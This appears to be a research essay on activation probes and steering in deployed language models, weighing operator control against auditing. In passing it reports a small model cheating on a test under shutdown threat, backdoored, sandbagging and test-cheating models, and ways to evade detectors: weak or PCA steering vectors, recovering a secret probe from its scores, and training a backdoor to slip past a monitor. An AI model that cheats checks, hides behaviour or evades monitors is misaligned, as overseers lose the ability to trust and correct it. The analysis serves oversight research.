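A probe may also be trained to read something other than the decision. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built a monitor for AI agents at Barclays, the British bank. The monitor reads activations before each step and predicts whether the step requires a tool. It was right 75.3% of the time on GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% on Gemma 3 27B, two open models.

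The probe was trained on labels taken from the correct next step in a dataset, not from what the monitored model did. GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in about a third of the steps that required one, and in roughly three quarters of these failures the probe had indicated that a tool was needed. This makes the probe useful for flagging missed calls, and it also means that the activations contained signs of what the task needed even when the model was about to do something else. The features the probe relied on most included ones for numbers and formal language, which suggests that it partly detects the kind of request that tends to need a tool.

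Tatsat and Shater removed some of these features from the probe's input and found that its output changed in up to four out of ten cases on GPT-OSS. This test shows what the probe depends on but nothing about the agent, as they acknowledge. They leave the question of causal control to later work.

Wu and colleagues found the same ambiguity. A separate program given only the text of the request identified the right tool about as well as a reading of the activations did. A correct reading may therefore reflect the topic of the request rather than a choice the model has made. On 20 multi-step airline tasks, replacing the models' own calls with the tool that the reading indicated changed success by between −30 and +5 percentage points. Their steering results are better evidence that activations contain a choice, since changing the activation changed the call.

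The most direct test of whether a predictive probe can stop bad behaviour is *Emotion steering moves cheat* (2026), which compares a probe that predicted a behaviour with directions that changed it. It is a weak source, though. An independent researcher ran the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, and LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, automatically rejected the post under its rule against text that language models helped to write.

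The model played a coding assistant that had failed a test seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again. It could cheat by setting a variable that falsely marked the problem as solved. The researcher trained a probe to distinguish responses that cheated from those that didn't, then subtracted the probe's direction from the model's activations at every token. Two language models judged the new responses in three conditions. Cheating didn't change on average according to one judge and fell by 9 percentage points according to the other, almost entirely because of a single condition.

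The one effect of suppression that both judges noticed was that the model more often described the cheat as using existing infrastructure. If that result holds, the edit changed how the model talked about cheating but not the cheating itself, which could easily fool an auditor who reads only the model's explanation.

Another direction worked much better. The researcher computed it from 100 pairs of stories about AI agents that acted with or without authorization. In seven of nine conditions, switching from negative to positive steering raised the cheating rate by 14 to 52 percentage points. In the condition with the largest effect, the model cheated 65% of the time without steering, 20% with negative steering and 72% with positive steering.

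The numbers are uncertain. For the same unaltered responses in the main scenario, one judge found cheating in 80% and the other in 33%, and only one judge assessed the authorization results. The two directions also came from different kinds of data, and the researcher applied them at different layers and in different ways, so the comparison can't establish why one worked and the other failed. It does show how a person might find a probe that predicts well, fail to change the model's behavior with it, and then succeed with a direction derived from different data.

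A probe may read a copy of the decision that has no effect on the behaviour, and this is a bigger problem for auditors than for operators. An operator needs only one direction that changes the behaviour and can test candidates on its own model until it finds one. If a probe fails, the operator loses some time but can still use the probe to run a gate. An auditor who fails to change a behaviour with a probe doesn't know whether the probe was reading such a copy or whether the behaviour has a second cause.

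### Why auditors need to make changes too

An auditor who can only read a model's activations has trouble telling whether the information found there affects the model's behaviour. Suppose a bank's model shows "immigrant" in its activations before it rejects a loan. The model may have rejected the applicant for that reason, or it may have represented the fact without using it. Comparing many applicants helps, but immigrants may also differ from other applicants in income or credit history. The direct test is to remove the direction that represents "immigrant" from the activations, run the same applications again and count how many decisions change.

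In the blackmail test, readings of the directions for "fake" and "fictional" suggested that Sonnet 4.5 recognised the test. Gurnee and colleagues had to remove such directions to find out that this recognition was one reason it refrained from blackmail.

Such experiments can also mislead. In the study of cheating, the researcher picked out one feature that seemed to represent cheating. Removing the feature raised the rate of cheating by about 25 percentage points, and so did adding more of it. If the feature controlled cheating, the two edits should have had opposite effects. More likely, both disturbed the model's reasoning in general. An auditor therefore needs permission to run control experiments, such as the tests with random vectors of equal length that Wu and colleagues used, as well as the edit itself.

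A strict rule that overseers may only read a model and operators may change it is therefore unworkable for serious audits. Auditors can make changes without gaining power over the public if they edit a copy of the model that answers only test questions, because no user receives the result. The same edit to the system the public uses would be control. The rule therefore has to depend on which of the two is being edited.

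An interface could maintain that line by letting the auditor request an edit without giving them the means to perform it elsewhere. The auditor would ask the developer's software to remove the direction for "immigrant" on 10,000 test applications. The software would compute the direction and return the number of changed verdicts, but not the direction itself.

The risk of a leak in the other direction is greater than it looks. Suppose that the auditor has a secret linear probe and the operator is allowed to see its score on each test case. The operator has the weights, so it can compute the activation $h_i$ for every case and write down one equation for each score $s_i$:

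$$\langle h_i, v\rangle = s_i$$

The models in Garg and colleagues' study have activations of 4,096 numbers. With exact scores on 4,096 sufficiently varied cases, the operator could recover the auditor's probe by solving for $v$. It could then train the model against the probe or try using $v$ to steer the model. Keeping the probe inside an enclave doesn't prevent this if the operator can see individual scores, so the operator should see only totals.

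## What internal access adds to an operator's other means

Suppose a car maker's chatbot keeps telling customers about a fault in the brakes of one model, and the company wants it to stop. Nobody there needs to look at an activation. Somebody can write an instruction into the system prompt, put a filter on the finished text, or train the model further on answers that leave the fault out. If the company holds the weights, it can also steer the model away from the subject or attach a probe to a gate. Roughly, the five means compare as follows:

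| | Cost | Precision | Reliability | Scale | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Almost none | Fair, some side effects | High | All users within minutes | Text that the model may repeat |
| Text filter | Noticeable extra computing | Depends on the classifier | Good on plain wording | All traffic | Refusals, replaced answers |
| Further training | Moderate to high | Hard to confine to one topic | Lasting | All users of that version | Changed weights |
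| Steering | Low once a direction exists | Side effects on other topics | Varies with layer, strength and context | All users or chosen ones | Code and vectors on the servers |
| Probe with a gate | Almost none | Weak on near neighbours of the topic | Misses disguised requests | All traffic, many topics at once | Refusals, replaced answers |

If the first three do the job, steering and probes add little to the company's power.

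### Steering against prompting and training

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on two open Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The task was to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. For prompting, another language model wrote the hidden instruction. For training and most kinds of steering, the researchers generated 144 short examples per concept, at a total cost of less than a cent.

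A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent English ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't win by making the model babble about bridges. These are the averages over 500 concepts (full fine-tuning, one of the three kinds of training, covered only 20):

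| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Further training (three kinds) | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering method the researchers designed | 0.543 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.098 |

The most familiar kind of steering uses the difference between two averages, as the refusal direction does, and it scored little more than a quarter of what a written instruction did. The gap between steering and prompting was also wider on the larger model. At one layer of the smaller model, the best steering method scored 0.63 and prompting 0.70. On the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07 and steering no higher than 0.63. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but commercial models are far larger than either and presumably better at following instructions.

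The methods ranked differently on a second task, recognising whether a passage contained a concept. Linear probes reached an average AUROC of 0.94, slightly above the 0.93 of a language model asked the same question. The probes' directions were therefore among the best for detecting concepts, although they were among the worst for steering. But a classifier that only counted words reached 0.91, perhaps helped by verbal habits of the model that wrote the test passages. Even so, an operator who wants to know what a conversation is about can get most of this accuracy from the text alone.

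*AxBench* measures how well a method puts a concept into an answer. It doesn't test removing a concept, which the car maker wants to do, or adding a slant too slight for a judge to notice, which a propagandist may want to do. Its ranking is therefore only indirect evidence about censorship.

The benchmark may also have been unfair to sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that the features were mislabelled, because a language model had written each label from texts that activated the feature. They instead matched features to the tags that people put on their own posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to politics, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On the larger Gemma model, the relabelled features steered about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of further training, had in the original benchmark.

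Prompting still outperformed feature steering and, like steering, did better with the simpler labels. Jørgensen and Hansen note that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow prompts. For an operator, that training is the reason to compare steering with prompting. The researchers also kept only the best matches between features and tags, whereas a censor starts with a topic and may not find a good feature for it. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it less useful in production than in research.

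### Side effects and fragility

Steering a model's features can damage its performance on subjects the operator didn't mean to change. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early test on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company has since replaced. Researchers turned 29 features related to social bias and political ideology up and down, then tested the model for bias and general knowledge. Within a moderate range of steering strengths, which was the same for all 29 features, the model kept most of its general knowledge. Beyond that range, its accuracy fell sharply.

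Within the range, steering changed the model's political answers. Turning up a feature labelled "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" raised the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. The same feature shifted anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration shifted them by only 3.9%. Another feature, which responded to discussions of gender bias, raised the score for gender bias by 10% and the score for age bias by 13%. An operator who tried to covertly bias the model on one issue would probably have biased it on several.

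The researchers had chosen the features by the texts that activated them, but a feature's effect on answers may not match those texts. Some features did have the expected effect. For example, turning up a feature for neutrality and impartiality lowered the bias scores in all nine categories tested, with at most a slight loss of accuracy on the same questions. In a small side experiment, hidden instructions had side effects comparable to those of steering, so imprecision may not be specific to working on activations.

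In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) reproduced Anthropic's main results on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, using publicly available sparse autoencoders. They could extract features and steer with them, but the effect of steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and they found it hard to tell features on similar themes apart. Because they had no access to Claude, they had to assume that what holds for Llama is evidence about Anthropic's models too. They conclude that the methods are not reliable enough for safety work, and that researchers should focus less on interpreting internal representations and more on predicting and controlling what a model outputs.

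*The Rogue Scalpel* adds that steering a model for harmless ends can weaken its safeguards against harmful requests.

How much this matters to an operator depends on the purpose. A company that controls one model can take a week to find the layer and strength that work for one topic, and nobody else needs to be able to repeat it. But the company can't choose the contexts, because users supply them. A hidden instruction has the same problem to a lesser degree. On present evidence, an operator has little reason to prefer steering when the only aim is to change what the model says.

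### Probes that watch every conversation

Reading activations adds more than changing them does, mainly because it costs little. The obvious way to monitor conversations is to have a second language model read them, as Anthropic did with the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which look for attempts to get help with dangerous weapons. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

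A probe avoids most of that cost because the model has already computed the activations in order to answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work through the arithmetic. A linear probe that reads all the layers needs about two operations for each number it reads. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, that comes to

$$2 \times 46 \times 4096 \approx 377{,}000$$

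operations per token. Running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

The team, all of them at Anthropic, trained a probe on Claude's activations and averaged its score over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not trip it. In tests on recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe alone did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. It flagged more harmless scientific questions, however. The researchers therefore built a system in two stages. The probe scores every exchange, and only when its score passes a threshold does the text classifier read the exchange as well. The final score mixes the two:

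$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The system ran in a shadow deployment throughout December 2025, scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic on to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. It used 3.5% of the computing that the previous generation of filters needed. If those filters used about as much computing as the ones from 2025, the new system adds less than 1% to the computing it takes to run the model.

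The 0.05% is the rate at which the system would have refused, rightly or wrongly. Some of the flagged users presumably did want help with a weapon, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on errors. It describes probes trained on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that Google has since put into the public versions of Gemini. The selected probe was about as accurate as having a language model judge each prompt, and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much. On a measure that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, its error was 2.6%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite.

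Performance varied considerably around the average. The probe gave false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of harmless questions about security, compared with 14% for the language model on the security questions. Both missed 8.6% of short, plainly worded attack requests. When another model had disguised the request as part of a story, the probe missed 42% and the language model 21%. The simplest design, a linear probe that averaged its score over the whole text, missed 99% of the attacks hidden among large amounts of code, because the few tokens that signaled an attack hardly changed the average. Designs that used the score of the most suspicious short stretch of text largely solved this problem.

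As at Anthropic, combining methods gave the best results. Sending the 8% of cases with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error are wide.

Both companies built these probes to stop serious crimes, but probes for any other target would save just as much computing. An operator could run a hundred linear probes like Anthropic's, each for a different subject, with less than half a per cent of the computing that one 4-billion-parameter classifier needs. Some could detect banned topics and others what the model infers about its user. A text classifier can also cover several subjects at once, but it requires running a second model on every word. Probes need so little computing that an operator no longer has to choose which conversations to monitor.

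### False alarms in a million conversations

Watching everyone has a statistical cost that doesn't depend on the watcher's motives. Suppose a probe gives a false alarm on 1% of the conversations that have nothing to do with its target, and an operator runs it over one million conversations. If 100 of them really are about building a weapon and the probe catches 90, the share of flags that are correct is

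$$\frac{90}{90 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900} \approx 0.9\%$$

The probe flags about 10,000 innocent conversations along with 90 guilty ones. A probe for plans to attend a banned protest would produce the same numbers if those plans were equally rare. About 10,000 people who mentioned no such plans would get a refusal or have an official read their messages.

A larger share of the probe's flags are correct when the topic is common. If 50,000 of the million conversations are about an election, the same probe correctly flags 45,000 of them and wrongly flags 9,500 others, so about 83% of its flags are right. A censor of a widely discussed subject can therefore trust a given probe's flags more than a safety team looking for a rare crime can. The censor may also care less about mistakes, because a citizen with only a state chatbot can't respond to a wrongful refusal by switching to a competitor, as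 a company's customer can if there is one.

A second stage helps in either case. Suppose a text classifier removes 95% of the false alarms in the weapons example and keeps 90% of the true ones. About 500 false alarms and 81 true ones remain, so 14% of the remaining flags are correct. This assumes the classifier doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found some support for this assumption. On jailbreak attempts, the scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two text classifiers. Internal access therefore gives the operator a check that takes little compute and is partly independent of the text classifier.

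An operator who only counts flags, or who regenerates flagged answers without telling anyone, can tolerate many errors. An operator who acts against the people behind the flagged answers should not, because at 14% precision about six out of seven of those people would still be innocent.

### What each means leaves behind

A hidden instruction is text that the model reads, so the model may repeat it to a user who asks in the right way, and an employee can copy it into an email. The public could argue about Grok's instruction to be more "politically incorrect" because anybody could quote it.

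Steering needs no written instruction, so there is none in the prompt to leak. The redirected tool calls in the experiments by Wu, Wang and colleagues didn't need one either. The operator can also switch steering on for one user and off for the next. This secrecy is probably the most important thing steering might add to an operator's means.

The change is still not completely hidden. The direction, the strength and the code that applies them are on the operator's servers, where staff and investigators can find them. Engineers have to know about the change to maintain it. Its side effects may also show up in the answers, as the shifts on immigration did in Anthropic's test, although a user who sees only a few answers would hardly notice.

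Like steering, further training and output filters add no text to the prompt. Further training does, however, produce a new version of the weights that an auditor could compare with the old one. A filter that silently replaces unwanted answers with newly generated ones leaves the weights unchanged too, and it works with an ordinary text classifier. But it causes a delay, because the operator has to check an answer before showing it. If the words have already appeared on the screen, the user sees them vanish, as the journalists testing Yi-large did. The filter also can only choose among answers that the model would give anyway. Steering doesn't have that limit, so it adds something for an operator willing to accept its unreliability.

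### Steering hidden reasoning without reading activations

Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and users often see little or none of it. An operator who can influence that reasoning can change the answer at a stage outsiders don't see. Influencing it doesn't necessarily require interpretability tools.

In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained two open models of 8 and 9 billion parameters to write special markers into their reasoning. One marker introduces the answer the model would give if it had to stop there. Two others indicate whether it will keep thinking or stop. To make the training data, the researchers cut existing reasoning off after each step, asked the model for its answer, and inserted that answer wherever it had changed. A separate program can then follow the reasoning by looking for the markers and intervene by forcing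 the model to write one.

The purpose was oversight. In one test, the model had to reach a series of objects on a grid while avoiding hazards such as lava. A monitor checked each provisional action against a set of rules. If the model settled on an unsafe action, the monitor substituted the last safe action the model had considered, or had it do nothing. When the model's reasoning ended in an unsafe action, it had included a safe one earlier more than 80% of the time. With the monitor, the success rate rose from 46% to 96%.

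Only the monitor's rule concerns safety. A shopping assistant could use the same arrangement with a rule that favours the shop's own brand. Whenever the model chose a competitor's product, the monitor would replace it with the last own-brand product the model had considered. The user would not learn that the model had considered the recommended product and then chosen another.

Forcing the markers is a less reliable way to control a model than substituting answers. On competition mathematics, both models always stopped when the monitor forced them to, but they continued only about a third of the time when it tried to make them continue. When they did continue, the first model never changed its answer, and the second changed its answer in only 16% of cases. A platform that tried to keep a model thinking until it reached the desired answer would often fail, but it could still stop the model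 early when the provisional answer was the one it wanted.

Cui and colleagues warn that a platform or intermediary could use the markers to steer a model's reasoning without the transparency or consent that users should have. Training the markers into a model requires access to its weights. After that, the platform or intermediary only needs to read the reasoning and control which tokens come next, and doesn't need access to the model's activations. A rule that denied operators interpretability tools would not prevent this kind of steering.

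## Can outsiders detect undisclosed steering?

A law could allow operators to steer their models as long as they disclose it. Customers, journalists and most researchers see only a service's outputs, so such a law would be hard to enforce if steering can't be detected from those outputs.

Camargo (2026) argues in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that outputs show less than people assume. The paper is a conceptual preprint by one consultant in São Paulo. It contains no experiments, and Camargo says it doesn't establish that any major provider secretly steers its answers. But its central argument is a short proof that anyone can check.

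### Influence inside an ordinary answer

Researchers who test a chatbot for political slant are testing the whole served system, though they tend to attribute any slant they find to the model. Besides the weights, the system includes hidden instructions, documents that the software looks up and adds to the prompt, any steering of activations, any adjustment of the scores from which the software picks the next token, and the sampling settings. An operator can slant the answers through any of these.

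The slant need not involve a false statement. Camargo gives the example of a question about regulation, which a model can answer accurately while stressing either consumer protection or compliance costs. An operator who makes the model more likely to stress compliance costs changes what users take away without inventing or forbidding anything. The operator could also steer more strongly when a user's profile suggests they are open to the message.

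Camargo calls the commercial version "Probability Placement". Search engines usually label sponsored results, but here the paid influence is part of the assistant's ordinary recommendation. The assistant might name the sponsor's product more often, describe it as "reliable", or mention a rival's drawbacks while omitting the same drawbacks in the sponsor's product. Earlier work had proposed auctions in which advertisers bid to influence the wording of generated text, but that text was openly an advertisement.

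Watermarking shows that operators can shift token probabilities in this way at scale. Systems such as Google's SynthID-Text slightly favour certain tokens in a pattern that a detector can recognise, with little effect on the quality of the text. An operator who wanted to favour a brand would need the same access to the token scores but a different rule for changing them.

### Two systems with the same outputs

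Suppose someone asks an assistant for the best accounting software, and the model names brand A with probability 0.40, brand B with 0.40 and brand C with 0.20. To keep the arithmetic simple, each name is a single token. Before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities, the operator adds the logarithm of 1.5 to A's score, the logarithm of 0.625 to B's and the logarithm of 0.75 to C's. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, so adding a logarithm multiplies the probability:

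$$0.40\times1.5=0.60,\qquad 0.40\times0.625=0.25,\qquad 0.20\times0.75=0.15$$

The results add up to 1, so softmax doesn't rescale them further. Suppose another company trained its model on reviews that happened to favour A, and this model, without any adjustment, names the brands with probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. A customer could ask both services the question a million times and still couldn't tell which one adjusts the scores.

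The same trick works for any probabilities the operator wants. If the model gives word $w$ the probability $P(w)$ and the operator wants $Q(w)$, the operator adds $\log\big(Q(w)/P(w)\big)$ to the score:

$$P(w)\cdot\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}=Q(w)$$

Camargo's proposition is that any output probabilities an operator can produce by adjusting a model's scores could also come from a different, unadjusted model. The only condition is that the model being adjusted must already give some probability to every word the operator wants to appear. Outsiders therefore can't tell from outputs alone whether an operator has adjusted the model.

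The proof deals with token scores, and steering activations is a cruder method that may not reach every target. The conclusion still holds, because any probabilities a steered model produces could also be produced by some other model without steering.

It holds only for someone who has nothing but outputs and makes no assumptions about the service. In practice there are often other clues. If two accounts ask the same question in the same minute and reliably get different brand shares, a single model with a single set of instructions can't explain the difference. If a slant appears overnight under an unchanged version name, somebody has probably changed something. Camargo also mentions response times and access to token probabilities as possible evidence. These clues narrow the list of causes, but they could still fit a hidden instruction, a steering vector or an undisclosed change of weights.

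Whether anyone did something wrong depends partly on what caused the model's output. Western models repeat Chinese censorship when people prompt them in Simplified Chinese, and Ball and Hackemann trace this to the available training text. A regulator who sees only the outputs could wrongly conclude that the operator told the model to censor, or could accept "it was in the training data" as an excuse from an operator who did tell it to.

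### How many questions it takes

It is much easier to show that answers have shifted than to show why. Suppose an auditor knows that the unsteered model recommends brand A with probability $p_0$ and wants to notice if the service now does so with probability $p_1$. The number of answers needed is about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of catching a real shift at 80%. Detecting a shift from 0.40 to 0.60 takes about 47 queries, while detecting one from 0.40 to 0.42 takes about 4,700, because a shift one-tenth the size needs roughly a hundred times as many queries.

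An operator can therefore hide by steering rarely as well as by steering gently. If the operator raises A's share to 0.60 in one in ten requests, the average share is again 0.42, and the auditor needs the same 4,700 queries.

These numbers assume a known baseline. An auditor can get one for an open-weight model by running the unsteered weights, but only the operator can do this for a closed model. The auditor may be able to compare this month's answers with last month's instead, but then both shares are estimates, and detecting the smaller shift takes about 9,500 answers from each month. If the operator has steered the service since launch, there is no unsteered month to use for comparison.

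The auditor may also not know which topic to test. Testing 1,000 topics with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms on an honest service. The auditor needs about 144 queries per topic to detect the larger shift while keeping the chance of any false alarm across all the topics at 5%. That is 144,000 queries in total, which a newspaper could run. Detecting the smaller shift would take over 14 million.

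For auditors who have no baseline, Camargo suggests a symmetry test. The auditor asks the service to compare A with B, then B with A, and checks whether it consistently ranks the same brand higher, though that brand may simply be the better product.

An operator who recognises a test can give the tester unsteered answers and keep steering everyone else. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore requires test prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Several thousand versions of one question about accounting software, all sent from one account, would not look like ordinary traffic.

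### Judging answers one at a time

An auditor could instead ask another language model whether each answer is manipulative. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested this in *Unknown Unknowns* on what they call hidden intentions, covert agendas in a model's outputs that can steer what users believe or do. They defined ten kinds, including commercial and political manipulation, false claims of expertise, deliberate vagueness and unsafe code.

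They first looked for examples in existing models, testing three models with five prompts for each kind. Every model produced at least one example of the kind it was tested for, but the standard was fairly loose. One example of emotional manipulation was Grok 3 mocking a user who had ordered a family-size pizza, which was rude but hardly covert.

For the main test they needed answers whose status they knew. They gave two small open models instructions that produced a given manipulation whenever a chosen topic came up, and collected responses to 4,000 prompts, half of which contained the trigger. Ten language models then acted as judges, each in two settings. In one, the judge knew which kind of manipulation to look for, and in the other it received only a general description. The researchers later added the newer GPT-5.4 and a setting in which the judge received all ten definitions. For the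 three models tested in every setting, the errors were as follows:

| Judge | | Knows the kind | Has all ten definitions | Has a general description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | False alarms | 10% | 29% | 19% |
| | Misses | 12% | 9% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | False alarms | 11% | 21% | 10% |
| | Misses | 18% | 18% | 27% |
| o3 | False alarms | 10% | 13% | 3% |
| | Misses | 22% | 33% | 52% |

The last column shows the most realistic case, since an auditor rarely knows what an operator is hiding. In that case, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative answers. Claude Opus 4, another judge, caught 98% of them but also flagged 66% of the harmless ones. Simple classifiers trained on examples did even worse when a familiar manipulation appeared in a new context.

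If one answer in a hundred is manipulative, only about 8% of GPT-4.1's flags would be correct when it is told what to look for, and about 4% when it isn't. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that auditors can't yet reliably detect covert influence in deployed models, although the law is based on the assumption that they can.

Most of the judges date from 2025, and better ones may follow, although the main difference with GPT-5.4 was fewer false alarms and more misses. The test was also easy in one respect, because the manipulation was visible in every manipulative answer. Probability Placement leaves no such sign in a single answer. The unsteered assistant would have recommended brand A in 40% of its answers anyway, so even a perfect judge couldn't tell whether steering produced a particular recommendation of A.

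### Asking the model whether somebody steers it

If a model could report changes to its own activations, a user could ask it whether it was being steered. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to report such changes. They added a vector for a concept, such as "London", to the activation at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way up the network. The model had to say whether a concept had been injected and, if so, which one. Some training examples contained random noise or no injection, and in others the prompt suggested the wrong concept.

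On 121 concepts that were not in the training data, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections and named the concept in 71.2%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. No model reported an injection when there was none. Before training, no model had detected more than 8.1%.

An operator could get past this detector by steering weakly. Gemma 2 9B detected none of the injections when the researchers added the concept vector at half strength, 56% at full strength and 94% at double strength. The trained model recognised vectors that pointed roughly the same way as those in its training, even if the researchers had computed them by another method. It almost never noticed vectors from principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, because these pointed in different directions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa point out that an adversary could use such vectors to avoid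 detection.

The training also made the models considerably worse at other tasks. Gemma's score on a general knowledge test fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Weakening the training's effect by a tenth preserved the detection and reversed some of the losses, but the mathematics score rose only to 33.2%. The Qwen models' scores fell less than Gemma's.

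Detecting the steering didn't help the models resist it. The researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers on 150 factual questions, and the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This is partly because strong steering made the original models produce incoherent text, while the trained ones still gave fluent wrong answers. The training also weakened safeguards. Without steering, the trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before training.

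In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce such reports. They gave three open models a list of ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and had the model answer with the label or "none". The models, which had no special training for the task, picked the right position in 44% to 66% of cases on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten.

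That is far better than the untrained models did in the earlier study, probably because these models only had to choose from a short list. The researchers also used the concepts, layers and strengths that had worked best in preliminary runs. The models were less reliable when nobody had changed anything. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of these cases on average. But with one set of shuffled labels, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly reported a change 87% of the time.

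Zou and colleagues traced the reports to two small groups of attention heads, the units that make up a model's attention layers. In the middle layers, 32 heads, about 3% to 4% of all heads, influenced whether the model reported a change. The researchers call these "gate heads", which are unrelated to the gates that block answers. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often, even though the injected vector was still there.

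An operator who holds the weights could therefore suppress the report and leave the steering in place. More simply, the operator could train the model to deny any steering or filter out questions about it. Zou and colleagues suggest monitoring the gate heads for signs that a model has detected a change, but this requires internal access, and an overseer with that access could look for the steering code directly.

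Steering awareness may be more useful when the developer and the operator are different companies. Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer could train it to report steering, so a company that later steered the model would risk exposure. That company could retrain the model to stop reporting steering, but this would take extra work and be hard to explain to an investigator.

### Comparing a model with a clean reference

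An auditor with access to activations can look for unusual behaviour without knowing what it is. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to do this that needs a suspect model and a second model the auditor trusts.

1. The auditor collects roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and records the suspect's activations on them.
2. The auditor trains the trusted model to reproduce those activations. It learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour, but not a behaviour that these prompts never trigger.
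3. The auditor runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for those on which their activations differ most.

The score for a prompt $x$ adds up the differences in direction over all layers:

$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way, so prompts on which the models agree score close to zero.

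In one test, the researchers trained a backdoor into a model so that it quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts. None of the groups contained the exact trigger, but the group about Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above ordinary prompts, so an auditor unaware of the backdoor would have known to investigate that topic. The method also worked on seven other models with backdoors, on a model that deliberately underperformed on tests, and on one that cheated on coding tasks.

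It was much weaker on political censorship, which is closer to what a state operator might want. Prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.85 for DeepSeek-7B, well below the 1.645 cutoff for the top 5%. The researchers can't say whether anyone installed the censorship on purpose, so even internal access doesn't fully solve attribution.

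Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the trusted model's. They report that the training couldn't hide the backdoor without damaging it. In the mildest version of one such attack, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. That success rate might be enough for a propagandist, though it might be useless to someone planting a sleeper agent. The experiment covered only this backdoor, and all the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

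The method finds behaviour that is in the weights. If an operator hands over the weights and keeps its steering code, there is nothing for the method to find. An auditor who also received activations from the served system wouldn't need a trained reference. Running the weights on the same input and subtracting would be enough:

$$h_\ell^{\text{served}}-h_\ell^{\text{recomputed}}=\alpha v$$

At the layer where the operator steers, steered and unsteered activations differ by the steering vector, apart from small rounding errors. But the operator supplies the activations that outsiders check, and could send unsteered ones instead.

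### Checking which model is running

Several recent tests check whether a service runs the model it advertises. They target companies that resell access to models and may quietly substitute a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that needs only text. The auditor runs the advertised model on its own computer and measures how surprising that model finds each answer from the service:

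$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$ (the negative logarithm of its probability under the model), $H_t$ is the average surprisal under the model's distribution, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of that surprisal. Honest providers use different sampling settings, which can shift the scores of all answers together. The test adjusts for this shift, then counts the answers that still score above 3, which are more common with a substitute model.

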